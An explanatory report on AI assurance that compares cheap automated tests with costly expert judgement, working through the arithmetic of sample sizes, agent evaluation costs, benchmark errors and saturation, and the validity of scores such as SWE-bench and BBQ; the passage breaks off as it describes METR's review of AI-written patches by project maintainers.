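# Automated Tests and Expert Judgement in the Assessment of AI Systems: Cost, Scale and the Limits of Metrics

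## What is compared, and the usual argument about cost

AI assurance is the work of finding out whether an AI system can be trusted and telling other people the result. Developers do it before they release a system, companies do it before they buy one, and auditors and regulators do it when they check on developers or companies. Some of the work consists of tests that a computer runs and scores automatically. People with relevant knowledge do another part, studying a system and its surroundings to reach a judgement. The two methods differ greatly in price, and a common view of how to divide the work between them is based on that difference.

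One way to assess a tool that reads job applications and passes some of them on to a recruiter is to run it on 1,000 old applications that recruiters have already sorted. A short program then calculates the percentage of cases in which the tool and the recruiters agree. The job runs overnight and costs almost nothing. Another way is to convene a panel with an employment lawyer, a psychologist who works on personnel selection, someone from a disability organisation and a few past applicants. Over several weeks, they ask who stops applying once a machine reads the applications, whether rejected applicants can find out why, and what happens in a town where every large employer buys the same tool. They then write a forty-page report, and may not agree on all of it.

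### Assurance and the UK spectrum

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, and both exercises fit that definition. Measuring means gathering data, in numbers or in words, on how a system functions and what it might do in different settings. Evaluating means assessing the risks and implications, for instance against benchmarks in standards or regulatory guidelines. Communicating ranges from an internal dashboard to a public certificate. The overnight program only measures. People still have to decide whether 85 per cent agreement is good enough for this employer, and to tell the applicants.

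The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), takes its five elements of an assurance exercise from that profession: three parties (the one responsible for the system, the one who checks it and the one who relies on the result), an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence, and a conclusion. Most of the disagreement over automated tests and expert judgement is about the criteria.

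The UK government arranges the available techniques on a spectrum. It puts qualitative assessments at one end, for matters with a high degree of "uncertainty, ambiguity and subjectivity", such as a system's potential risks and societal impacts. It puts quantitative assessments at the other end, for what people can measure objectively and with a high degree of certainty, such as a system's performance on a specific metric or whether it conforms with a legal requirement.

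CDEI had described a similar spectrum in 2021. Impact assessment is at the qualitative end because it deals with future harms, which nobody can observe yet, and it requires, in CDEI's words, "expertise and subjective judgement". At the opposite end is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated requirement, though CDEI stated plainly that nobody can formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair. The techniques in between include the bias audit, which examines inputs and outputs for unfair differences between groups; the compliance audit, which reviews whether an organisation follows its own policies and the law; and performance testing, which compares a system with quantitative requirements set beforehand.

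### The basic terms

A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number. Suppose the recruiters had found 200 of the 1,000 old applicants suitable, and the tool passes 250, of whom 150 are among those 200. Its accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that match the recruiters', is 85 per cent: 150 correct passes plus 700 correct rejections. Its precision, the share of the passed applicants who are suitable, is 150 out of 250, or 60 per cent. Its recall, the share of the suitable applicants whom it passes, is 150 out of 200, or 75 per cent. The choice among these depends on what the employer is after. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a body of nine countries and the European Union, uses hiring as its own example: recall matters to a firm that fears missing strong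 candidates, precision to one that wants to filter out the underqualified. (A tool that rejected everybody would score 80 per cent on accuracy here, and zero on recall.)

In this example, the recruiters' old verdicts are the ground truth, meaning the answers that the tester treats as correct, though they may well be wrong. Documentation from the AI company Anthropic gives a simpler case, in which people have labelled 1,000 tweets by sentiment and a program checks whether the model's labels exactly match theirs.

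A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which allows people to compare systems. GPQA-Diamond, for example, is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. NIST, the US standards institute, used it and two other benchmarks in a statistical study of 22 large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

A grader is the program, language model or person that decides whether an output is good. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares the three from an engineer's standpoint. Graders written in code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle, because they fail valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. Model graders handle open-ended work and catch more nuance than code, but they cost more and can give different verdicts on the same output. Human experts set the standard for quality, but they are slow and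 expensive.

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade the outputs of an AI system. NIST (2026) describes one that splits an AI-written text into separate claims and checks each claim against the source the text cites. Such a judge usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points, that a person could also use for grading. Anthropic's sample rubric for a customer-service system that handles refunds covers whether the system showed empathy for the customer's frustration, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the company's actual policy.

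An impact assessment is a structured inquiry, usually before deployment, into who may be affected by a system and how. *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), outlines an example for a tool that writes job descriptions. Before buying the tool, the organisation consults potential applicants and the regulators for data protection and equality. They point out that the tool's language might put off qualified people, so the organisation arranges for a trained employee to review every description before it goes live. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* lists retrospective inquiries separately, as impact evaluations.

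In this report, a construct is the property an assessment is meant to measure, such as usefulness or fairness, as distinct from the score that stands for it. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it.

### Four distinctions under one name

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) states the usual contrast compactly: quantitative information consists of the values of well-defined metrics, and qualitative information is what nobody can meaningfully reduce to metrics. That is a contrast between kinds of result. In ordinary use it carries a good deal more. "Quantitative" suggests a machine at work, a standard that everyone accepts and a technical fact about the model, while "qualitative" suggests a person, a dispute about values and something to do with society. It helps to ask separately:

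- Does the assessment end in a number or in words?
- Does a machine or a person do the grading?
- Have the people concerned settled the criterion, or do they dispute it?
- Does the assessment concern a property of the model or an effect of its use?

All four questions have opposite answers for the two assessments of the hiring tool, so the example makes the usual contrast look natural. For many other assessments, the answers are a combination of the two.

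Carbon emissions are a societal effect that falls mostly on people who never use the system, and they can be calculated from metered electricity use. If a service uses a million kilowatt-hours in a year, and the grid emits 0.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the service accounts for 200 tonnes. People can disagree about what to include, such as the making of the chips, but no panel has to deliberate over each system. Effects of this kind can also arise before anyone uses the system. Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) observe that current assurance approaches generally overlook collective harms from the development of AI, such as resource extraction, and concentrate on harms to individuals and harms at or after the point of use. A societal effect can therefore go unassessed for reasons that have little to do with how hard it is to measure.

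Human graders also don't always give their results in words. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's evaluation programme ARIA combines expert annotations with feedback from human testers and aggregates the results into a tree that an evaluator can inspect level by level. Canada's government has gone further by scoring impact assessments, which CDEI placed at the far qualitative end. As CDEI described it in 2021, Canadian departments had to answer 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation for an automated decision system. The scored answers determined the system's impact level, so this numerical measure of societal effects depended on what officials wrote in a form.

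The reverse combination is just as easy to produce. An LLM judge can take the hiring tool's rejection letters and write three pages on how an applicant might read them. This is a qualitative report without a human author, though it may not be reliable.

In the remaining mixed cases, the measurement is mechanical but the criterion is open. A program can calculate in seconds how often the hiring tool passes women and how often it passes men. The UK government's guide expects the parties to a bias audit to ask, with the help of technical standards, what size of gap is acceptable and which definition of fairness to judge it by. Criteria can also be disputed when they have little to do with society: Anthropic notes that experts may disagree on whether an AI-written research summary is comprehensive, which is a property of the text alone. The UK spectrum puts conformity with a legal requirement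 at its measurable end, which is odd because only some requirements are as plain as a deadline. Others, such as the duty not to discriminate unfairly, have been argued over in court for decades, and lawyers and auditors usually check compliance with them.

These mixtures matter for cost because only one of the four distinctions, who does the grading, affects it directly. The usual argument is that if an assessment concerns an effect on society, its criterion must be open to dispute, so only a person can grade it, and the assessment will therefore be slow and expensive. Each of these steps may hold in a given case, but none holds by definition.

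### The argument in five premises

People seldom set the argument out in full, though its parts are common in guidance from governments and companies. Put plainly, it runs:

- P1. Some properties of an AI system have a criterion that people can fix in advance and a machine can apply.
- P2. Testing those properties is cheap, and testers can repeat the test on any system.
- P3. The resulting number tells the testers what they want to know.
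- P4. Other properties, societal impact above all, depend on context and on values that no fixed criterion captures.
- P5. Only expert judgement can assess those, and expert judgement is costly and does not scale.

The conclusion is that assurance programmes should automate the first group of assessments and keep their experts for the second.

P1 is a modest claim. One clear case is enough to make it true, such as a sum with a single right answer. A finding that the group is much smaller than it looks, because criteria that seemed fixed turn out to reject good work, could count against it. For example, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, on a test about booking a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader marked it as a failure.

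P2 has plenty of practical support. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says automated evaluation offers scale and consistency, and Anthropic advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions to a few that people grade carefully. Evidence against P2 would be large costs that the price of a single run leaves out, for writing the questions, checking the answers and replacing the test when it is no longer useful. A test that works on one system but has to be rebuilt for the next would also be evidence against it.

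P3 matters more than its place in the list suggests, because a cheap test is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Evidence against P3 would include systems that score well but do badly at the job the score was meant to predict. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that such evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", though they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

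Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued for P4 at a US workshop in 2024. The National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* reports her view that people can assess the impact of AI accurately only if they understand the systems within their societal context. NIST takes a related view in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method by which each organisation builds an assessment to fit its own uses. A measure of a serious social effect would weaken P4 if people with different values accepted it and it carried over from one setting to another. Carbon emissions are one candidate, but it is unclear how many others there are.

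P5 claims that experts are scarce and that only experts can do the assessment, and either claim could be false without the other. The scarcity is well attested. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists skills among the main challenges of the assurance market, and in an industry survey cited by the UK government, 31 per cent of respondents named a complete lack of qualified AI governance professionals as a key challenge. CDEI's *Helping recruiters to innovate responsibly with data-driven tools* (2021) noted that recruitment teams often lack the specialist knowledge to assess what they buy. But scarcity does not show that only experts can do the assessment. That claim would be weaker if an LLM judge agreed with experts as often as they agree with one another, if experts looking at the same system reached incompatible verdicts, or if rejected applicants noticed harms that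 the specialists miss.

Even if all five premises were true, the conclusion would also require each property to fall wholly into one group or the other. The UK government does not assume this, and recommends combining techniques from across the spectrum. One of its examples shows the difficulty with the assumption. An auditor finds that a company's tool for sifting job candidates is more likely to pass people who live in a certain area. A program can count that, but the auditor has to know something about who lives where to see that an address may stand in for ethnicity, age or disability.

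## Why some properties are cheap to test, and what the price leaves out

The overnight test of the hiring tool costs almost nothing because recruiters had already read the 1,000 applications and recorded their verdicts. The employer had paid for that work for another purpose, and the test program only has to compare the tool's output with those verdicts. Without those records, the program would still finish overnight, but somebody qualified would first have to read all 1,000 applications, and the test would cost about as much as the recruiters' time.

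P1, the premise that a machine can apply some criteria that people fix in advance, concerns only the comparison of the columns. P2, the premise that such tests are cheap and work on any system, depends on the total cost of testing, which varies with who fills in the first column and how often.

### What makes a test cheap

Automated tests are cheapest when the criterion is already fixed, a program can check the answers, there are many similar cases, and testers can reuse the test on other systems. GPQA-Diamond, the set of multiple-choice science questions that NIST used, meets all four conditions. Each question has one correct letter, a few lines of code compare the model's letter with it, and the same questions work on any language model.

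A program can also grade answers more complex than a single letter. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system edits the code to fix a problem, and a program then runs software tests to see whether the fix works. Two systems may fix the same problem in quite different ways and both pass, without anybody reading their code. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, call grading by code the ideal default for this kind of outcome, such as whether a file exists or a number is exact.

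Careful design can also make part of an open-ended task testable against a fixed criterion. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation describes a test at Changi General Hospital of an application that summarises patients' medical reports and recommends how to monitor each patient. It is hard to write a rule for a good summary, but the recommendation follows from a standard guideline, a decision tree, so the testing company Softserve could check it with scripts. One script compared the facts the application had extracted with the facts a human expert had established. Another worked out which recommendation those facts led to on the decision tree.

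So P1 is true, and it covers more than sums and multiple-choice questions. But someone with medical knowledge still had to decide which facts matter. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report. A summary that omits this number may be useless even if everything else is right, but a program that weights all facts equally would give it a good score.

### What a large number of cases buys

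A program can grade the thousandth answer as easily as the first. The number of answers matters because a test score is an estimate. Suppose a system gets a proportion p of n questions right, and the questions are a random sample of all the questions of that kind. The standard error, which is roughly how far the score typically lands from the system's true accuracy, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a system answers 80 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score will contain the true accuracy about 95 per cent of the time, so the tester can report 80 per cent, give or take 2.5 points. On 100 questions the margin is 7.8 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

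A large test can still include too few people from a particular group to measure results for that group precisely. The hiring tool's accuracy of 85 per cent is based on all 1,000 applications and has a margin of error of 2.2 points. Its recall of 75 per cent is based only on the 200 suitable applicants, so the margin is 6 points. If 40 of those 200 are disabled and the tool also passes 75 per cent of them, the margin for that group is more than 13 points. An employer who wants to know whether the tool treats disabled applicants as well as others may need more applications than it has ever received.

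Comparisons need more cases too, because both scores have errors. If one system scores 80 per cent and another 82 per cent on separate samples of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 points, so chance could explain the gap. The margin is usually smaller when both systems answer the same questions, since they tend to fail on the same hard ones. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examines this problem for buyers of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. For each of seven benchmarks, the study took the agents with the best accuracy for their cost and ordered them by cost, so that each step up meant paying more for a higher score. For 27 of the 35 steps, the results were too close to show that the more expensive agent was better.

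Rare failures call for a different calculation. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see at least one failure with confidence c, the tester therefore needs

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

cases. For a failure that occurs once in 100 cases, and 95 per cent confidence, n is about 300. Most testers in Singapore's 2025 pilot used a few hundred cases, according to the AI Verify Foundation. A test of that size without a single failure would still leave room for any failure rarer than about one in 100. For a chatbot that holds 10,000 conversations a day, that could mean nearly 100 failures a day.

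In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing company Guardrails AI says that catching a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time with 99.99 per cent confidence takes approximately 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. The formula gives about 92,100. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one such failure is only 63 per cent, and 99.99 per cent confidence is possible only for failures about nine times as common. The correct figure strengthens his conclusion that blind brute-force testing is untenable. An expert who spent five minutes on each of 92,100 answers would need more than four years of full-time work.

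A program can test at a scale that no group of experts can match, but the formulas assume conditions that a program cannot provide. The cases must be independent and representative. Ninety thousand rewordings of one question about refunds won't uncover a failure that occurs only in Tamil conversations. The grader must also recognise failures, and if it misses half of them, the test needs about twice as many cases. In the pilot, 13 of the 17 participants had difficulty finding or generating relevant test data, which made it the most common problem by a wide margin.

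### When a test pays for itself

The following figures are invented, but they show how much the price depends on reuse. Experts write 1,000 questions with answer keys for $50,000, and a machine grades each answer for $0.02. The alternative is to take 1,000 questions from users at no cost, without answer keys, and pay an expert $25 to grade each answer. After N answers, the automated test has cost $50,000 + $0.02N, and expert grading has cost $25N. The costs are equal when N is 50,000/(25 − 0.02), or about 2,000 answers, which is the number two systems produce if each answers all 1,000 questions.

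| Systems tested | Answers graded | Automated test | Expert grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $50,020 | $25,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | $50,040 | $50,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | $50,400 | $500,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | $52,000 | $2,500,000 |

The automated test costs twice as much as the experts for one system, but about 2 per cent as much for 100 systems. In every row, an automated answer costs less than a thousandth as much as an expert's, so that ratio is little help in estimating the cost of a test until one knows how often people will use it.

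This is a problem for tests built for a single setting. The testers in Singapore's pilot did not use ready-made benchmarks for risks that depended on context, such as whether answers drawn from a company's internal documents were accurate and complete. Most put together test data for the particular application, and many projects took the two organisations 50 to 100 hours in total. A project that took 75 hours and used 300 cases would have spent 15 minutes on each case. Those hours include deciding what to test, which experts would have had to do anyway, but an expert could have read an answer or two in 15 minutes. At the invented prices, a 1,000-question test built for one setting and run once costs more than it saves.

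Such a test can still be worth its cost if the organisation runs it after every update, because each new version counts as another system. Developers, at least, often update their systems. But P2 is about testing any system, and an airport would have little use for the hospital's scripts.

Building tests may also become cheaper. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents three hours each, with $100 for the agent's own work and $100 for trial runs, to build a test that would reproduce the scores of 14 established benchmarks. The best of these tests put about 75 per cent of pairs of models in the same order as the benchmarks did. The ceiling was 91 per cent, because the benchmarks disagree with one another. If a good test cost $200 to build, it would become cheaper than the experts in the invented example after eight answers. But the $200 excludes the cost of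 the existing tasks, graders and scores that the agents could inspect, which other people had already paid for. Only four of the eight agents that completed the exercise built a test that ordered pairs of models better than a simple sample of 120 public questions, chosen using quotas that people had designed.

Zhang and colleagues separate the cost of building a test from the cost of running it, because the running cost recurs for every new model. Two of their agents built tests with similar numbers of questions but very different running costs. The less expensive test favoured short tasks that a program could check, while the other kept long professional assignments and used a language model to grade them.

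### The cost of running the system

The invented example leaves out the cost of getting answers from the system. This is usually small for a model that replies with a single letter. But an agent may take dozens of steps on one task and call a language model at every step, and the tester pays for those calls whoever grades the result. If each task costs $10 to run, the total is $10.02 with a machine grader and $35 with an expert, so using the expert costs about three and a half times as much, compared with more than a thousand times as much for grading alone.

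Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made 21,730 agent runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, using nine models on nine benchmarks. Each run was an attempt at one task, and the total cost was about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. The average cost of evaluating an agent ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to over $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, where agents have to navigate websites. The team left one model, Claude Opus 4.1, out of that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

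Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, analysed the costs on the same leaderboard, and Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected June 2026 figures for three more recent models:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one full run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | median $22, highest $180 | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Verified, short version | 50 | median $163, highest $1,600 | Ndzomga |
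| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | median $140, highest $2,829 | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $715 to $935 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641 to $2,270 | Shi and colleagues |

A few hundred dollars is still less than a panel of experts would charge for several weeks. But developers pay it again whenever they change the agent, and Shi and colleagues put the number of runs in a single development cycle in the dozens. The cost also depends partly on the scaffold, the software around the model that handles its tools and memory. Kapoor and colleagues found two combinations of model and scaffold whose accuracy on Online Mind2Web differed by only two percentage points, although one cost $171 and the other $1,577. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a Hugging Face community article from April 2026, cites another comparison of agents in which the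 cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. It also reports that evaluating one new model architecture on The Well, a scientific benchmark that doesn't involve agents, takes about 960 hours on an H100, a chip for AI data centres.

A single run also may not show how reliable an agent is. An agent that completes a task in 70 per cent of attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 34 per cent chance of succeeding all three times. To measure reliability, a tester has to repeat every task and pay full price each time. Kapoor and colleagues, who had $40,000 to spend, ran each combination of model and scaffold once per benchmark.

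*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because the best models are bigger and generate much more text before they answer. Overall, benchmark runs in the paper's data cost as much as before or more, though its figures for SWE-bench Verified come from only 21 data points and are very uncertain. Tests should therefore get cheaper for an assurance firm that checks whether systems reach last year's standard, but they will probably get more expensive for a body that has to test the newest systems.

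Researchers have found ways to shorten benchmarks. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks, because tasks that almost every agent solves, or almost none, do little to distinguish between agents. When he tried shortened benchmarks on agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, the best selection of tasks still ranked 90 per cent of pairs correctly, but estimates of the agents' scores became much less accurate. A shortened benchmark is therefore good enough for a buyer who wants the better of two agents, but not for a hospital that requires an agent to get 95 per cent of cases right, because the hospital needs an accurate score.

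Shi and colleagues keep all the tasks but stop an agent partway through each one, once a small statistical model can predict from its behaviour whether it will succeed. On three benchmarks, this saved 13 to 26 per cent of the steps, and the predictions were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time. Stopping early changed an agent's overall score by one or two points on average. The savings are useful, but even by the lowest estimate, the cost of running frontier models triples each year, which would cancel them within months.

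Testers need time as well as money. Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week before Kapoor and colleagues wrote shared software for it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some safety testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that benchmarks for models' security skills are becoming too expensive to build as larger tests use more computing power. High costs also affect who can test models. Kapoor and colleagues thank OpenAI for credits to evaluate its models. Accepting credits is a sensible way for academics to save money, but it makes an outside test depend partly on the company whose models it evaluates.

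### Errors, repair and saturation

Benchmarks contain mistakes, and finding them takes skilled people. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for their runs on TAU-bench when they discovered that a ready-made agent in the benchmark's official files contained examples from the test. They had to discard that agent's results.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that found a larger flaw in SWE-bench Verified. The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, a group that models often failed to solve. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and it no longer regards the benchmark as a good measure of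 coding ability. The audit qualifies P1 a little, because the machine applied its criterion exactly as written, thousands of times, but people had written that criterion badly for many of the problems.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, needed corrections on a similar scale. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Few people can write such problems, and probably not many more can tell whether an answer key is wrong.

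The repaired tier did not stay useful for long. When it appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of the problems. By September 2026, about 14 months later, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them.

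Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model the process. They express how well a question separates the leading systems as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best systems. The function φ has its peak at zero, so a question is most informative when its difficulty matches that ability, and it loses value as the systems improve. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for exposure: how far the question has leaked into training data, or developers have tuned their systems to questions like it. Esposito and Zhang go on to assume that the cost of writing a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because fewer and fewer people are able to write it. This seems plausible, but the model assumes it and cannot show how steep the rise is.

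Exposure creates a difficulty for P2, because reusing a test makes it cheap but also less informative. Each time developers run a public test, look at the failures and adjust their system, later scores become a weaker guide to how it will handle new cases. Wattamwar and colleagues advise developers to use one set of questions for these adjustments and hold back another for the final test, which means writing more questions. Keeping questions secret slows this decline, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them. Esposito and Zhang favour protecting the questions while making the procedures for writing and checking them public. They also expect companies to spend too little on maintaining good benchmarks, since a company that does so bears the full cost and receives only part of the benefit.

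If harder questions in the invented example cost $500 each to write and check instead of $50, the test becomes cheaper than the experts only after grading about 20,000 answers, which means 20 systems instead of two. A developer that tests a new version every week will reach that number in five months. A hospital that buys one system every few years won't, and the questions will probably be too easy to be informative long before its twentieth purchase.

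## When a score does not measure the property

Suppose the employer tests the hiring tool on thousands of applications, with no mistakes in the records and a tiny margin of error, and finds that it agrees with the recruiters 85 per cent of the time. The employer wanted to know whether the tool picks people who will do the job well. The test can't show this, because nobody followed up the applicants whom the recruiters passed, and nobody knows how the rejected ones would have done. If the recruiters tended to mark down people with career gaps, a tool that copied the habit would score higher than one that corrected it.

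P3 is the premise that the score measures the property testers want to know about. A low price and a large sample are not evidence for P3, so testers have to check it separately.

### From a property to a number

The vocabulary for this kind of check comes from the social sciences, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied it to computing in *Measurement and Fairness*. They focus mainly on constructs that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a person's socioeconomic status. Operationalisation is the step in which researchers choose what to observe and how to turn it into a number. Each choice is an assumption. If researchers measure socioeconomic status by income, for example, they will rate an artist with a fortune and a small income far too low.

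Even when a score is calculated correctly, the method can still misrepresent the property it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Universal Credit, a UK welfare payment. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window that began when the person applied. Someone who was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits.

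Jacobs and Wallach sort the checks on a measure into reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if it gives about the same result each time when the thing being measured hasn't changed. They cite a statistical model that estimates teachers' effectiveness from changes in their pupils' test results. It gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

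Validity is harder to check, because a measure can be perfectly consistent and still be off target. A simple model shows why. Let a system's score on case i be

xᵢ = q + b + eᵢ

where q is the quality the tester cares about, b is a constant bias, and eᵢ is a random error that differs from case to case. Over many cases the random errors cancel out, and the average approaches q + b. The margin of error reflects only eᵢ. With ten thousand questions a tester will know q + b very precisely, and will still have no idea how large b is.

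The bias may also differ between groups. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do it more often and by more, according to research that Jacobs and Wallach cite. A million profiles would therefore give a precise but exaggerated estimate of the difference in height between men and women.

### Four kinds of validity in one example

An assessor can use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a score is valid. A case from US healthcare illustrates the main ones. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues investigated it, and Jacobs and Wallach discuss it at length. Some programmes offer extra help to patients with complex health problems, and many healthcare providers used software to choose the patients. The software was based on the assumption that people with the greatest needs would benefit most, and it measured need by predicted cost of care.

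*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. Cost lacks content validity as a measure of how ill people are, because it also depends on how easily they can get treatment. A patient who can't get to a doctor runs up small bills, however ill she is. Somebody who knows the health system could spot this problem from a description of the software, before collecting any data. Content validity is harder to establish when people disagree about the construct. They disagree about fairness, for example, and metrics based on different ideas of it can conflict.

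*Criterion validity* is how well a score agrees with a separate outcome that the assessor has reason to trust. When the score is meant to forecast that outcome, it is usually called predictive validity. Obermeyer and colleagues compared predicted costs with patients' actual health and found that Black patients were in worse health than white patients with the same predicted cost.

*Construct validity*, the broadest of the four, concerns whether all the evidence about a score fits the idea that it measures the property. Two common checks are whether the score rises and falls with other measures of the same property (convergent validity) and whether it is unrelated to properties it should not measure (discriminant validity). Only 18 per cent of the patients whom the software picked were Black. Given the racial disparities in American health, Jacobs and Wallach would have expected the opposite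 pattern, if anything. They include seven aspects in construct validity, among them content and predictive validity, which some disciplines keep separate.

*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the score. The healthcare programmes gave additional help to patients who already found it easier to get care, which widened the disparities. A model that forecast every patient's costs perfectly would have passed any automated test of its accuracy and still have sent the help to the wrong patients.

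### How benchmarks fare

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how much of this evidence benchmark makers provide. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most published between 2020 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. After a language model screened those, 29 experts selected and read 445 papers, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an existing one.

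| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the property it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures the property | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

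Almost half of the definitions (47.8 per cent) were of properties whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. The choice of questions was also a problem. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results are a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues also consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics. They are more doubtful when people cite GSM8K scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. A benchmark therefore can't be certified as valid once and for all, because validity depends on the conclusion drawn from the score.

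The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review. A benchmark may be sound even if its authors never presented evidence that it is, but a buyer cannot tell.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They expected benchmarks for the same property to produce similar rankings, and benchmarks for different properties to agree less. After dropping eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems, they found that benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly agreed. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they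 agreed with one another, so the two labels may refer to much the same thing.

For benchmarks of safety properties, however, the correlations between rankings were often close to zero or negative. This was true of bias, refusal of harmful requests and the detection of unsafe content. Desai and colleagues caution that "bias" may cover several distinct properties, so two good benchmarks could disagree because they measure different ones. A buyer would still be wrong to treat a single bias score as a measure of bias in general.

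Desai and colleagues' most striking case is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. When Desai and colleagues compared rankings, BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report no other bias result when they release a model. A company could therefore report progress on bias when it had only improved its model's reasoning.

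### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

In SWE-bench Verified, the set of open-source coding problems, a model writes a patch, meaning a proposed change to the code. Open-source projects have maintainers who decide which changes to accept, so their decision is an obvious outcome to compare the score with. The benchmark uses software tests instead. Epoch AI explains that some of these tests should begin to pass with the model's patch, and the others should continue to pass.

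In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the program's verdicts with those of project maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 problems. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR didn't tell them who had written which patch. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

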